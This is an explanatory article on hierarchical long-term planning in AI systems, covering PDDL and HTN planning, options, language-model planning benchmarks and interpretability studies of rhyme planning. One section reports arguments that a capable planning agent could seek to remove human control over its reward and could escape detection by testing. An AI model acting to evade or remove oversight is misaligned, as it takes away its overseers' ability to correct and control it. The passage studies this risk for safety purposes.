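# Hierarchical long-term planning in AI systems: why it is weak, and what scaffolds, training and search add

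## What is hierarchical long-term planning?

Hierarchical long-term planning is a way of reaching a distant goal in stages. A planner chooses a few intermediate goals, works out the steps that lead to each, and revises both when events don't go as expected. People do this when they write a thesis or move house. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, trace the machine version to about 1966 and the need to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. The subject has become more important because language models, which are programs trained on large bodies of text, now work as agents that run tools, read the results and pursue a goal over many steps.

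### States, actions, goals and plans

Suppose a tenant is moving from a flat in Leeds to one in Glasgow. A *state* describes how things stand at one moment, such as where each box is, where the van is and who holds which keys. An *action* turns one state into another. Its preconditions must hold before anyone can carry it out, and its effects hold afterwards. A *goal* is a condition that the final state must meet. In this example, the goal is that every box is in the Glasgow flat and the landlord in Leeds has his keys back. A *plan* is a sequence of actions or subgoals meant to turn the present state into one that meets the goal.

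Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, distinguishes achievement goals like the tenant's, which must hold at the end of the plan, from maintenance goals, which must hold in every state along the way (the cat never gets out into the street). It also lists transient goals, which the plan must meet at some point (someone reads the gas meter), and resource goals, such as keeping down the cost of the van.

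Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation created for the first International Planning Competition in 1998. In PDDL, loading a box might look like this:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?b - box ?v - van ?p - place)
  :precondition (and (packed ?b) (at ?b ?p) (at ?v ?p))
  :effect (and (in ?b ?v) (not (at ?b ?p))))
```

The names with question marks are variables that a planner replaces with specific objects. The precondition requires the box to be packed and in the same place as the van. The effect puts the box in the van and removes it from its previous location. Anything not listed in the effect stays the same. A second file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

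A state *s* can be represented as the set of facts that are true in it. An action *a* is possible in *s* if all its preconditions belong to *s*, and it leads to the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), where del(*a*) is the set of facts the action makes false and add(*a*) the set it makes true. A sequence of actions is a plan if each action is possible in the state produced by the earlier ones and the last state contains every fact in the goal. A program can check a plan one action at a time, but finding one is harder.

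*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines an agent's planning horizon as how far ahead it considers the consequences of its actions. The textbook calls an agent that looks only one step ahead "greedy or myopic". For example, a myopic tenant packing a moving van loads whichever box is nearest the door and later finds that the wardrobe no longer fits.

### Why long plans are hard to find

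If the tenant needs 20 steps and has 5 possible actions at each, there are 5^20 sequences to consider, or about 9.5 × 10^13. A program that checked a million sequences a second would need about three years to check them all.

That figure somewhat overstates the difficulty. Loading the books and then the pans leaves the van in the same state as loading them in the reverse order, and a program that remembers the states it has visited need not explore one twice. But the number of states also grows quickly. If each of 30 boxes can be in the old flat, the van or the new flat, the boxes alone allow 3^30 arrangements, about 2 × 10^14. There can also be far more than 5 choices at each step. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million possible versions of a single "load" action in a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations.

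*Classical* planning assumes a world that the planner can observe completely, where each action has one certain outcome and nothing changes unless the planner acts. Even then, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and no known method is fast on all of them. This describes the worst case, however, and many practical problems are much easier.

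Subgoals are one reason why. Suppose the tenant sets four: everything packed, the van loaded, the old flat clean and its keys returned, and the boxes in the new flat. If each takes 5 steps, a planner can search for each separately, checking at most 5^5 = 3,125 sequences per subgoal, or 12,500 in total. A program that checks a million sequences a second now finishes in about a hundredth of a second. In general, *k* subgoals replace a search of size *b*^*d* with *k* searches of size *b*^(*d*/*k*), where *b* is the number of choices per step and *d* is the length of the plan.

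The saving holds only if the subgoals are the right ones and nearly independent. The tenant's four subgoals can conflict. The easiest way to achieve "van loaded" is to load everything, including the vacuum cleaner, but then nobody can clean the flat. Aiello and Georgievski call this a deleted-condition interaction: a step in one part of the plan destroys a precondition of a step in another part. In their "double-cross" case, each of two steps destroys a precondition of the other. A planner that solves each subproblem in isolation cannot detect either interaction in advance.

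Some problems do not split into useful subgoals. The known methods for solving a Rubik's Cube all disturb pieces already placed and restore them later, so "one more piece in position" is a poor subgoal. Many other problems divide well. Lipovetzky and Geffner proved in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* that many standard test domains can be solved in low polynomial time when the goal is a single fact. For the usual test goals, which combine several facts, they used the same simple search procedure to split the goal into subgoals and to solve each one.

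A wrong subgoal need not be a serious problem if the planner notices it before execution. If the tenant has three candidates for each of the first three subgoals and only one combination works, a planner that tries all 27 combinations still examines at most 337,500 sequences. The serious mistakes are those the planner discovers only during execution, such as when the tenant has already returned the keys and a sofa is still upstairs.

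### Tasks and methods

Two formal accounts of hierarchy have shaped the field. The older is the *hierarchical task network* (HTN), first used in 1975 in a planner named NOAH. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) defines an HTN planner as one that receives a sequence of tasks and repeatedly breaks them into simpler subtasks until only primitive tasks remain, which an agent can execute directly. The rules for breaking up a task are called *methods*. For example, "move house" might have one method for people with a driving licence, which begins with hiring a van, and another for people who can afford a removal firm, which begins with calling one. The planner picks a method whose preconditions hold, and may have to go back and try another.

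*HDDL* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2019) extended PDDL to cover such problems. Its running example is a delivery, which fits the tenant's van well. The task "deliver" has a single method with four ordered subtasks: get to the package, pick it up, get to its destination, and drop it. "Get to" is itself a compound task with three methods. One of them, for places with no direct road between them, is to get to an intermediate place and then drive on from there. Because this method contains the task it breaks up, a two-line description can generate a route of any length.

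Unlike a classical planner, an HTN planner therefore looks for actions that accomplish the given tasks using the given methods, and the problem need not specify a final state. People write these methods by hand, and the methods already contain much of the solution. The 2000 International Planning Competition disqualified an HTN planner called SHOP because flaws in its hand-written knowledge led it to produce plans that did not solve the problems, and planning researchers then disputed whether supplying such knowledge amounted to cheating. Hierarchy also does not always make planning easier. Aiello and Georgievski note that if methods may call one another without limit and subtasks may interleave, whether a plan exists is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. HTN planners are fast in practice because they have good methods, so a system needs another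 way to get them when no expert has written any.

### Options

The other account comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and reward. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, proposed to treat a whole course of action as if it were a single action, which they named an *option*. It has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start the option;
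- a policy, a rule that selects the next action in each state while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

In their example, an option for opening a door can start whenever a door is present. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open. Similarly, "Load the van" can start when the van is outside and the boxes are packed. Its policy chooses each box by what still fits, and the option ends when the flat is empty or the van is full. An HTN method expands into a list of named subtasks, whereas an option's policy chooses each action based on the current state.

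Sutton and colleagues measured the benefit in a small grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Their program gave each cell a *value*, an estimate of how good it is to be there given the distance to the goal, and improved the estimates in repeated sweeps over the grid. When the program considered only single-cell moves, correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per sweep, and after two sweeps most cells still had the initial value of zero. When it used options of the form "go to that hallway", values spread a room at a time, and every cell had an accurate value after two sweeps.

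The goal in that test was itself a hallway, so the hallway options could reach it. Sutton and colleagues then moved the goal to the middle of a room. Because the options lead only to hallways, the program also needed the single-cell moves to complete the task. Using both, it closely approximated the right values everywhere by the fourth sweep. Ready-made subgoals therefore suit some goals better than others, and an agent restricted to them may miss the best route. Adding options can also slow planning down, as it did in earlier work that Sutton and colleagues cite.

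### Fixed plans and revised plans

In the classical setting, a plan can be complete before anyone acts because nothing unexpected can happen. But the tenant's van may arrive late, or the lift may be out of order. A *fixed* plan stays the same whatever happens, while a *revised* plan changes as results come in, and the agent has to decide how often to reconsider it.

Sutton and colleagues give an exact rule for that decision. Let Q(*s*, *o*) be the value of continuing option *o* in the current state *s*, and V(*s*) the value of choosing afresh. The agent should break off whenever V(*s*) is larger. They prove that an agent following this rule does at least as well as one that always finishes each option it starts, if the estimates are correct.

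Systems built on language models divide in the same way. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) distinguishes "comprehensive" planners, which set all subgoals in advance, from "incremental" ones, which generate them as feedback arrives. Its own system is incremental and plays TextCraft, a text-only version of the building game Minecraft in which making one item requires making several others first. A "manager" network proposes a subgoal, and an "employee" network acts until it reaches the subgoal or runs out of steps. The manager then proposes the next one. During training, the manager practises in a simulation that includes the employee, and a subgoal counts as achievable only if that employee can reach it within the step limit. On this view, whether a subgoal is good depends on the abilities of whoever has to carry it out.

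### Where a language model can plan

A language-model agent can plan in three places. One is inside the network. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the computation behind each token could already represent something the model will write much later, without any sign of it in the text so far.

Another is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. An observer can often read the strategy there. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) examined the reasoning of Google's Gemini models on Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The model often chose to put every block on the table first and then build the required stacks. This two-stage hierarchical plan wastes moves but is easy to get right.

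The third place where planning can happen is the *scaffold*, the software around the model that calls it repeatedly, stores its notes, runs its tools and checks its work. For example, a scaffold can keep a list of subgoals in a file and give them to the model one at a time. Success on a long task does not by itself show which of the three did the planning, and strength in one can hide weakness in another.

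### Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards discounted. Sutton and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 per step in the grid of rooms, so a reward 20 steps further off counted for about an eighth as much. For a language model, the actions are pieces of text or calls to tools, and the reward may be as simple as whether a finished program passes its tests.

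Long tasks make this difficult because the agent gets one reward at the end and must work out which of its many decisions mattered, a problem researchers call *credit assignment*. Lu and colleagues use a crude rule that gives every step of a successful attempt equal credit, less if the attempt was long, and gives every step of a failed attempt none. Subgoals ease the problem because the employee learns from reaching the next subgoal instead of waiting for the finished item.

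*Test-time compute* is the computation a system uses while solving a task, as opposed to during its training. A model can use it to write a longer chain of thought, make several attempts and keep the best, or search through a tree of possible futures. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name in their planning problems with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially longer chains of thought, in some cases up to its limit of 65,536 tokens.

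### Why long-term planning concerns safety researchers

Long-term planning could let an AI system finish a month of useful work, but it might also let the system pursue an aim that nobody wants. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that if people might withhold reward from an advanced system whose objective is to maximise it, the system has a strong incentive to remove their control over the reward, given the chance. They extend the argument from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general. They also doubt that testing would expose the danger in a sufficiently capable agent. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, explains that a test of whether a system would escape human control has to avoid giving it a real chance to do so. Cohen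 and colleagues conclude that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

The forum post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* raises a similar concern without relying on reward. An agent that switches to a new target at each obstacle will not reliably reach its original one. If that is right, developers who select systems for success on long tasks are also selecting for persistence, whether they mean to or not.

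Both are arguments about what capable planners would tend to do, and neither is based on observations of existing planners. Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. The concern grows with the range of things an agent can do and how well it can plan. A long horizon alone is not enough to raise it, since a program that schedules removal vans six months ahead can take no action that would affect its owner's control.

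## Can current models find a plan when the world is fully described?

Language models mostly failed at classical planning problems until 2024, even though these problems state every rule, the initial state and the exact goal. In the most demanding comparison since then, the best model solved slightly more problems than the winners of the last International Planning Competition. Models did much worse in two other recent tests, partly because they were older or smaller and partly because the tasks were of a different kind.

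### The case that language models cannot plan

Much of the early evidence came from Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle in which a hand moves one block at a time. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, or take it off one. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, described such problems to language models in English. Its standard problems are small, with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps.

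*PlanBench* also contains Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version with the same rules but different words. Normally the hand can pick up a block if the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it and the hand is empty. In the disguised version, the model can "Attack" an object if "Province", "Planet" and "Harmony" hold. Afterwards "Pain" holds and the other three do not. A classical planner solves both versions equally well because it uses only the structure of the rules. Language models before late 2024 solved at most a few percent of the disguised problems.

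Kambhampati concluded from results like these that language models retrieve plans, or pieces of plans, that resemble ones in their training text, and do not construct them from the rules. Text about stacking things is common, so a retrieved plan may look right when a problem uses those familiar words, but there is little similar text to draw on when the problem is about attacking a province. Corrêa and colleagues summarise the wider view that models are sophisticated pattern matchers that write fluent text but cannot reason through a problem of many steps. Kambhampati still thought models could be useful for proposing plans for a separate program to check.

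Mystery Blocksworld is an imperfect test of that account, because people would probably also do worse at the puzzle with the names scrambled, and nobody would conclude that they cannot plan. The substitute words also have distracting meanings. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), an evaluation by Kambhampati's group, describes a case in which Google's safety filter rated a Mystery Blocksworld prompt "medium" for dangerous content and stopped Gemini 1.5 Pro from answering it.

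Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, isolated the effect of names more carefully. They renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld problems while keeping every possible move and every shortest plan the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The models never refused, but they produced more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold. Names therefore matter a good deal, at least for the open models of up to 72 billion parameters in these experiments, but 40% is far more than a model should manage if it depended on familiar words.

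The first big improvement came with o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and had trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Kambhampati's group reported that the model solved 97.8% of the 600 standard Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery versions. It solved 37.3% when random strings replaced the names, a test on which earlier models had scored zero. In a second domain, with more possible actions at each step, it solved 94% of 200 problems and 52% of the disguised versions.

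These results are hard to explain by retrieval alone, but o1-preview was still not a reliable planner. On a further 110 harder Blocksworld problems, its accuracy dropped quickly, even with the ordinary names. It also did not consistently write more reasoning when a problem required more search, which suggests that it was not searching systematically.

### A comparison with competition planners

Corrêa and colleagues created a much harder test of 360 tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated new tasks to reduce the risk that the answers were in a model's training data. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps.

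Each model received the problem in PDDL, along with two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write a search program or call a planner. A plan counted only if it passed the validation program VAL. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues gave three classical planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The planners were LAMA, a common baseline in this research, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition.

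Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 233, GPT-5 205, Gemini 2.5 Pro 161 and DeepSeek R1 157. Among the planners, Scorpion Maidu solved 234, DecStar 227 and LAMA 204. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain each system solved, including the versions in which random strings replaced all the names.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
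|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stack blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (paint a pattern with robots) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (carry passengers in a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (collect samples and send data) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto goals) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
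| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliver packages by vehicle) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total (of 360) | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is too small to show that it is the better planner. It solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with the real ones, which gives some idea of how much a single attempt can vary. The classical planners also have different strengths, and taking the best of the three in each domain gives a total of 253. It is safer to conclude that the best language model had become roughly as good as the best planners on these tasks. That is still a remarkable change, since GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably came from GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning.

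The models did best in domains with repetitive action patterns, such as Childsnack and Spanner. They still trailed clearly in three others:

- In Rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34. These tasks involve up to 29 vehicles, which share the work of collecting samples, taking images and transmitting data.
- In Miconic, all three planners solved every task and Gemini solved 36. A lift can always carry its passengers one at a time, so finding some valid plan takes little search. With up to 470 passengers, however, writing the plan out without a slip takes a lot of bookkeeping, and that is probably where the models failed.
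- In Sokoban, Gemini solved 15 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The player can push a box but never pull it, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A planner has to look ahead before it commits.

With random names, GPT-4.1 fell from 20 solved tasks to none, as Kambhampati's argument would predict. DeepSeek R1 lost 41% of its solved tasks and GPT-5 lost 26%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%. However, Gemini's reasoning shows that it often identified a domain from its structure alone, such as Sokoban from a puzzle about pushing things around a grid. It did this consistently for Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, so Corrêa and colleagues warn that exposure to similar tasks in training may have helped it there.

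The model never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Its total fell by seven tasks across those four domains and by seven across the four it did recognise, so recognition cannot explain much of the result. The model may still be retrieving something more general, such as a procedure for a kind of problem that starts by putting every block on the table. But it would still have to apply that procedure to a new arrangement of perhaps hundreds of blocks and get every step right, which most people would call planning.

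Corrêa and colleagues also point out that language models need far more computing resources than classical planners. Their planners run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds, whereas DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. A language model also doesn't guarantee that its plan is valid, or that it will find one whenever one exists. The comparison accepted any valid plan, however long, but classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. The newest model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, dates from early 2026, and later models may well do better.

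### Why SokoBench and ACPBench Hard gave lower scores

In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion using a far simpler puzzle. They reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between, so the only solution is to keep moving in the same direction. They varied the corridor's length from 5 to 100 squares and accepted an answer only if it exactly matched the correct string of moves.

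DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B (an OpenAI model that anyone can download) did reasonably well on short corridors. Their accuracy declined once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and they almost always failed in the longest corridors. Monti and colleagues suggest that this reflects a fundamental limit on planning ahead.

A corridor involves no choices, though. The model has to count squares in a row of characters and write that number of moves, and Monti and colleagues believe that miscounting is the main cause of the errors. If a model has a probability *p* of slipping at each square, its chance of getting a corridor of length ℓ right is about (1 − *p*)^ℓ. When *p* is 2%, that chance is 60% for 25 squares and 13% for 100. The formula fits the general shape of the results, but GPT-5-mini did unexpectedly well at length 50, and Monti and colleagues suspect that it had memorised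 something.

In another test, GPT-5-mini described the corridor in PDDL and a classical planner did the planning. This helped only slightly. The planner usually returned a valid solution to the wrong problem, because the model's description did not match the map. The model no longer had to plan, so the fault lay in how it read the map.

The format of the problem can therefore matter more than its difficulty. The PDDL tasks of Corrêa and colleagues name each location separately, so a model doesn't have to count characters to know where a box is. DeepSeek R1 solved 10 of their 45 Sokoban tasks, which have up to 78 boxes, although it failed in long corridors with a single box. GPT-5, the larger version of GPT-5-mini, produced a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps, so there is evidently no general ceiling near 25 moves.

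*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests eight skills that a planner uses, rather than the ability to produce whole plans. It has 130 questions on each skill, drawn from 13 domains. One type of question asks for every action that is possible in a given state, and another for the facts that an action would change. Others ask for the first impossible step in a faulty plan, or for a *landmark*, a fact that must become true at some point in every successful plan.

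The 15 models tested included o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 but neither GPT-5 nor any Gemini model, and most scores were below 65%. The strongest overall, o1-preview, scored 89% on the effects of an action and 80% on choosing a next action that brings the goal closer. It scored only 44% on listing the possible actions and 12% on naming an action that can never become possible.

Kokel and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that the models lack even the basic ability to identify which actions are possible. GPT-oss 120B scored 0% on listing the possible actions but 78% on choosing a good next one, and a good next action has to be possible. A list earned credit only if it was complete and contained nothing extra. With partial credit, o1-preview's score on these questions would rise from 44% to 57%. o1-preview scored 26% on finding the first impossible step, but 86% of its wrong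 answers were off by one. It seems to have found roughly the right place and miscounted, much as the models in the corridors did.

Two other features of the test probably lowered the scores. Kokel and colleagues limited most models to 1,000 tokens per answer and the two GPT-oss models to 4,000, a small fraction of what Gemini 3.1 Pro used on some of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks. The limit may well have cut short the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, which normally reasons at length but did worse than the company's ordinary language model, DeepSeek V3, on six of the eight skills. The main test also described each problem only in English. When Kokel and colleagues added the PDDL version, DeepSeek V3's average rose from 39% to 47%.

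Some questions are also harder than finding a plan. To plan a move, a tenant needs one sequence of steps that works. To show that something can *never* happen, he would have to rule out every sequence. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found that this difference persists in newer models. They gave the same questions to open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families and fitted a statistical model to the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two separate abilities explained the pattern better than one:

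- *Operational reasoning* means judging whether an action is possible and what it changes. It improved with larger models and longer reasoning.
- *Structural enumeration* means working out which states and actions are reachable at all, and which facts every plan must pass through. It hardly improved with either.

Qwen3.5-27B found the first impossible step in 93% of cases, compared with 78% for the best model that Kokel and colleagues tested. Yet it correctly answered only 7% of the questions about actions that can never become possible. On a related question about facts that can never become true, it scored 57% unaided and 70% when the researchers supplied a complete list of what was reachable. When it had to write a program to produce that list, its score fell to 35%, mostly because it described the problem wrongly in the program.

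So the age of the models explains only some of the low scores on ACPBench Hard. Huang and colleagues tested no model above 27 billion parameters and none of the leading proprietary ones, so the systems that did well on full planning tasks may not have the same weakness.

Losing track of the state is still a real problem, and more than an effect of counting characters. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested models without tools on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a small grid. The models made invalid moves because they lost track of where the tiles were. They also looped or stopped too early, which are failures of search. A model that is weak at either state tracking or search will do badly on a long enough plan.

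### What a full description leaves out

In all these tests the model receives the rules, but real tasks seldom come with them. The tenant moving to Glasgow has no list of preconditions, and he may not learn that the sofa's legs must come off until he tries to get it through the door. The tests also have exact goals. A validator can check that block A is on block B, but not that someone has settled comfortably into a new city. An agent with a goal like that must first decide what would count as success.

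The tests also show little about whether a model can choose good subgoals, which matters most for hierarchical planning. A model can pass by writing a flat list of several hundred actions. The landmark questions come closest to testing this, because a landmark is a subgoal that every plan must reach. o1-preview scored 56% on them, and GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 29%. But naming one such subgoal is much easier than dividing a year's work into parts that do not interfere with each other.

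Most of these tests also give the model no feedback. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) adds it. The paper uses 50 tasks written in plain English, ten of them unsolvable, and checks every action against a hidden PDDL model. When the models had to write a complete plan in advance, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When they acted step by step and could inspect the state at any time, the best result was 40%.

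Acting is in principle no harder than planning in advance, because an agent can read the description, write the whole plan and then carry it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove this for their setting, so the shortfall is due to the agents. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed runs ended when they tried an action whose preconditions did not hold. Ending a run after one such action is strict, but some real mistakes also end a task.

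The models also identified fewer than 10% of the unsolvable tasks as unsolvable. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier result of 27% for o1-preview on unsolvable Blocksworld problems. One of the four models they tested was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an older and cheaper Google model, so their figures may understate what the strongest current systems can do.

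## Does learning to predict the next word prevent planning ahead?

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token of a text, and they write their answers one token at a time. Writing this way does not rule out planning, though critics have long suspected that such a system can only improvise. Training on the next token is a more serious problem, because on at least one simple task it fails to teach a model to look ahead. Researchers have still found plans inside several networks, including language models, but the plans in language models are short.

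### Writing one token at a time

A model that writes one word at a time can in principle still plan ahead, just as a person can plan a speech before giving it. The probability of any answer with words *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ to a problem *p* equals P(*r*₁ | *p*) × P(*r*₂ | *p*, *r*₁) × … × P(*r*ₙ | *p*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ₋₁). A model that estimates each of these factors correctly will produce good plans as often as the source it learned from. To estimate the first factor correctly, it may have to work out much of the answer internally before it writes anything, and writing the words in order does not prevent this.

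A common objection to next-word prediction is that small errors build up over a long answer, as they seem to have done in SokoBench's corridors. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe this as a failure to carry out a plan. A model that picks a good next step 99% of the time has mostly learned what to do, and software around it could check for errors and go back. The objection also assumes that only one answer is correct and that the model can never repair a mistake, which is too pessimistic for many tasks.

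### The star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan were more worried that a model might never learn to choose good steps. They tested this with a route-finding task on a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a central node. The model receives a list of the connections in random order, the start (always the centre) and the goal (the end of one arm), and must write out the path.

Suppose the star has two arms, 7→12→45→3 and 7→88→20→61, and the goal is 61. The correct answer is 7, 88, 20, 61. The only difficult step is choosing 88 over 12. The model could follow both arms to their ends, or it could trace the path back from the goal, which is easier because only one connection leads into 61 and only one into 20.

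During training, however, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own output, a method called *teacher forcing*. When it has to predict 20, its input already includes 88, so it only needs to look up the connection that starts at 88. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut works for every node after 88. The model soon predicts all of these nodes without using the goal, and training on them then no longer helps it learn to trace back.

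The model can then learn the proper method only from the choice of 88. To get it right, the model has to chain several lookups together, and a single wrong lookup makes the result useless. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five lookups, there would be 100,000 combinations, and only one would do better than chance. A model with four of the five right would still perform at chance, so it cannot improve gradually. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn such a task grows exponentially with the number of operations.

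Their experiments used a small transformer (the network design behind most language models), the larger pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different design. Each model trained on up to 200,000 examples until it made no errors on them. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than picking an arm at random. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this happened even with two arms and paths of five nodes. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

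Reversing the answers let even models trained from scratch learn the task, because a path that starts from 61 has only one possible next node at each step. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried *teacherless* training, in which the model predicts the whole path at once and is given meaningless placeholders instead of the correct earlier tokens. In most cases this was too hard for the models to learn. It worked on some of the easier graphs, and GPT-2 Large learned the nodes closest to the goal first, which suggests that it had learned to trace the path back from the goal.

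These repairs show that the networks could represent a solution and that the form of training caused the failure. The experiment doesn't show how often training on ordinary text causes the same failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of novels that open with a conflict and later use a backstory to resolve it. They suspect that a model trained on these would write contrived endings, because it would never learn to plan the backstory before it writes the conflict, but they did not test this. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a further problem: a model that has not learned the early decision will probably get it wrong when it generates its own text, and will then build on the mistake.

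### Plans inside language models

Researchers often look for plans inside a network with a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some piece of information from the network's internal activity. A successful probe is weak evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict the future output of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although counting like this requires no plan. Their stricter test requires an internal representation of a future word to cause the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Researchers can check this by changing the representation and seeing what the model writes.

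In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from their own company, Anthropic. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had broken the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

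When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the middle of the line to fit. They also suppressed both words and strengthened a feature for "green", which changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For instance, a couplet about moonlight now ended "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

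This is good evidence that the model sometimes picks a word in advance and writes towards it. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems, either because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some of the features. They also say that their published examples are success cases, and that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

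Other groups have since looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 of them, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how a model's activity at the end of a line differs between two rhyme sounds, then added that difference at a single token at the end of the first line. With this change, Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing".

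To check that the earlier words led up to the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in that word again. All the models returned to the intended rhyme more often than chance, including base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. Next-token training on ordinary text therefore seems to teach at least some planning, despite the failure on star graphs.

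Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal in models from one billion parameters up, but their results support a weaker claim for most of the models. The intervention worked in every model at the last word of the first line, which the next line has to rhyme with. A model could refer back to that word as it generates the next line, and favour words that suit the sound, without ever choosing an ending in advance. Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B also responded strongly at the line break, as Haiku did.

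Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the same divide with another method. They replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, although with only five pairs of prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never switched. A probe could also read information about the rhyme at the line break in those two models, but they evidently did not use it there. The Llama model is more than twice the size of Gemma, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

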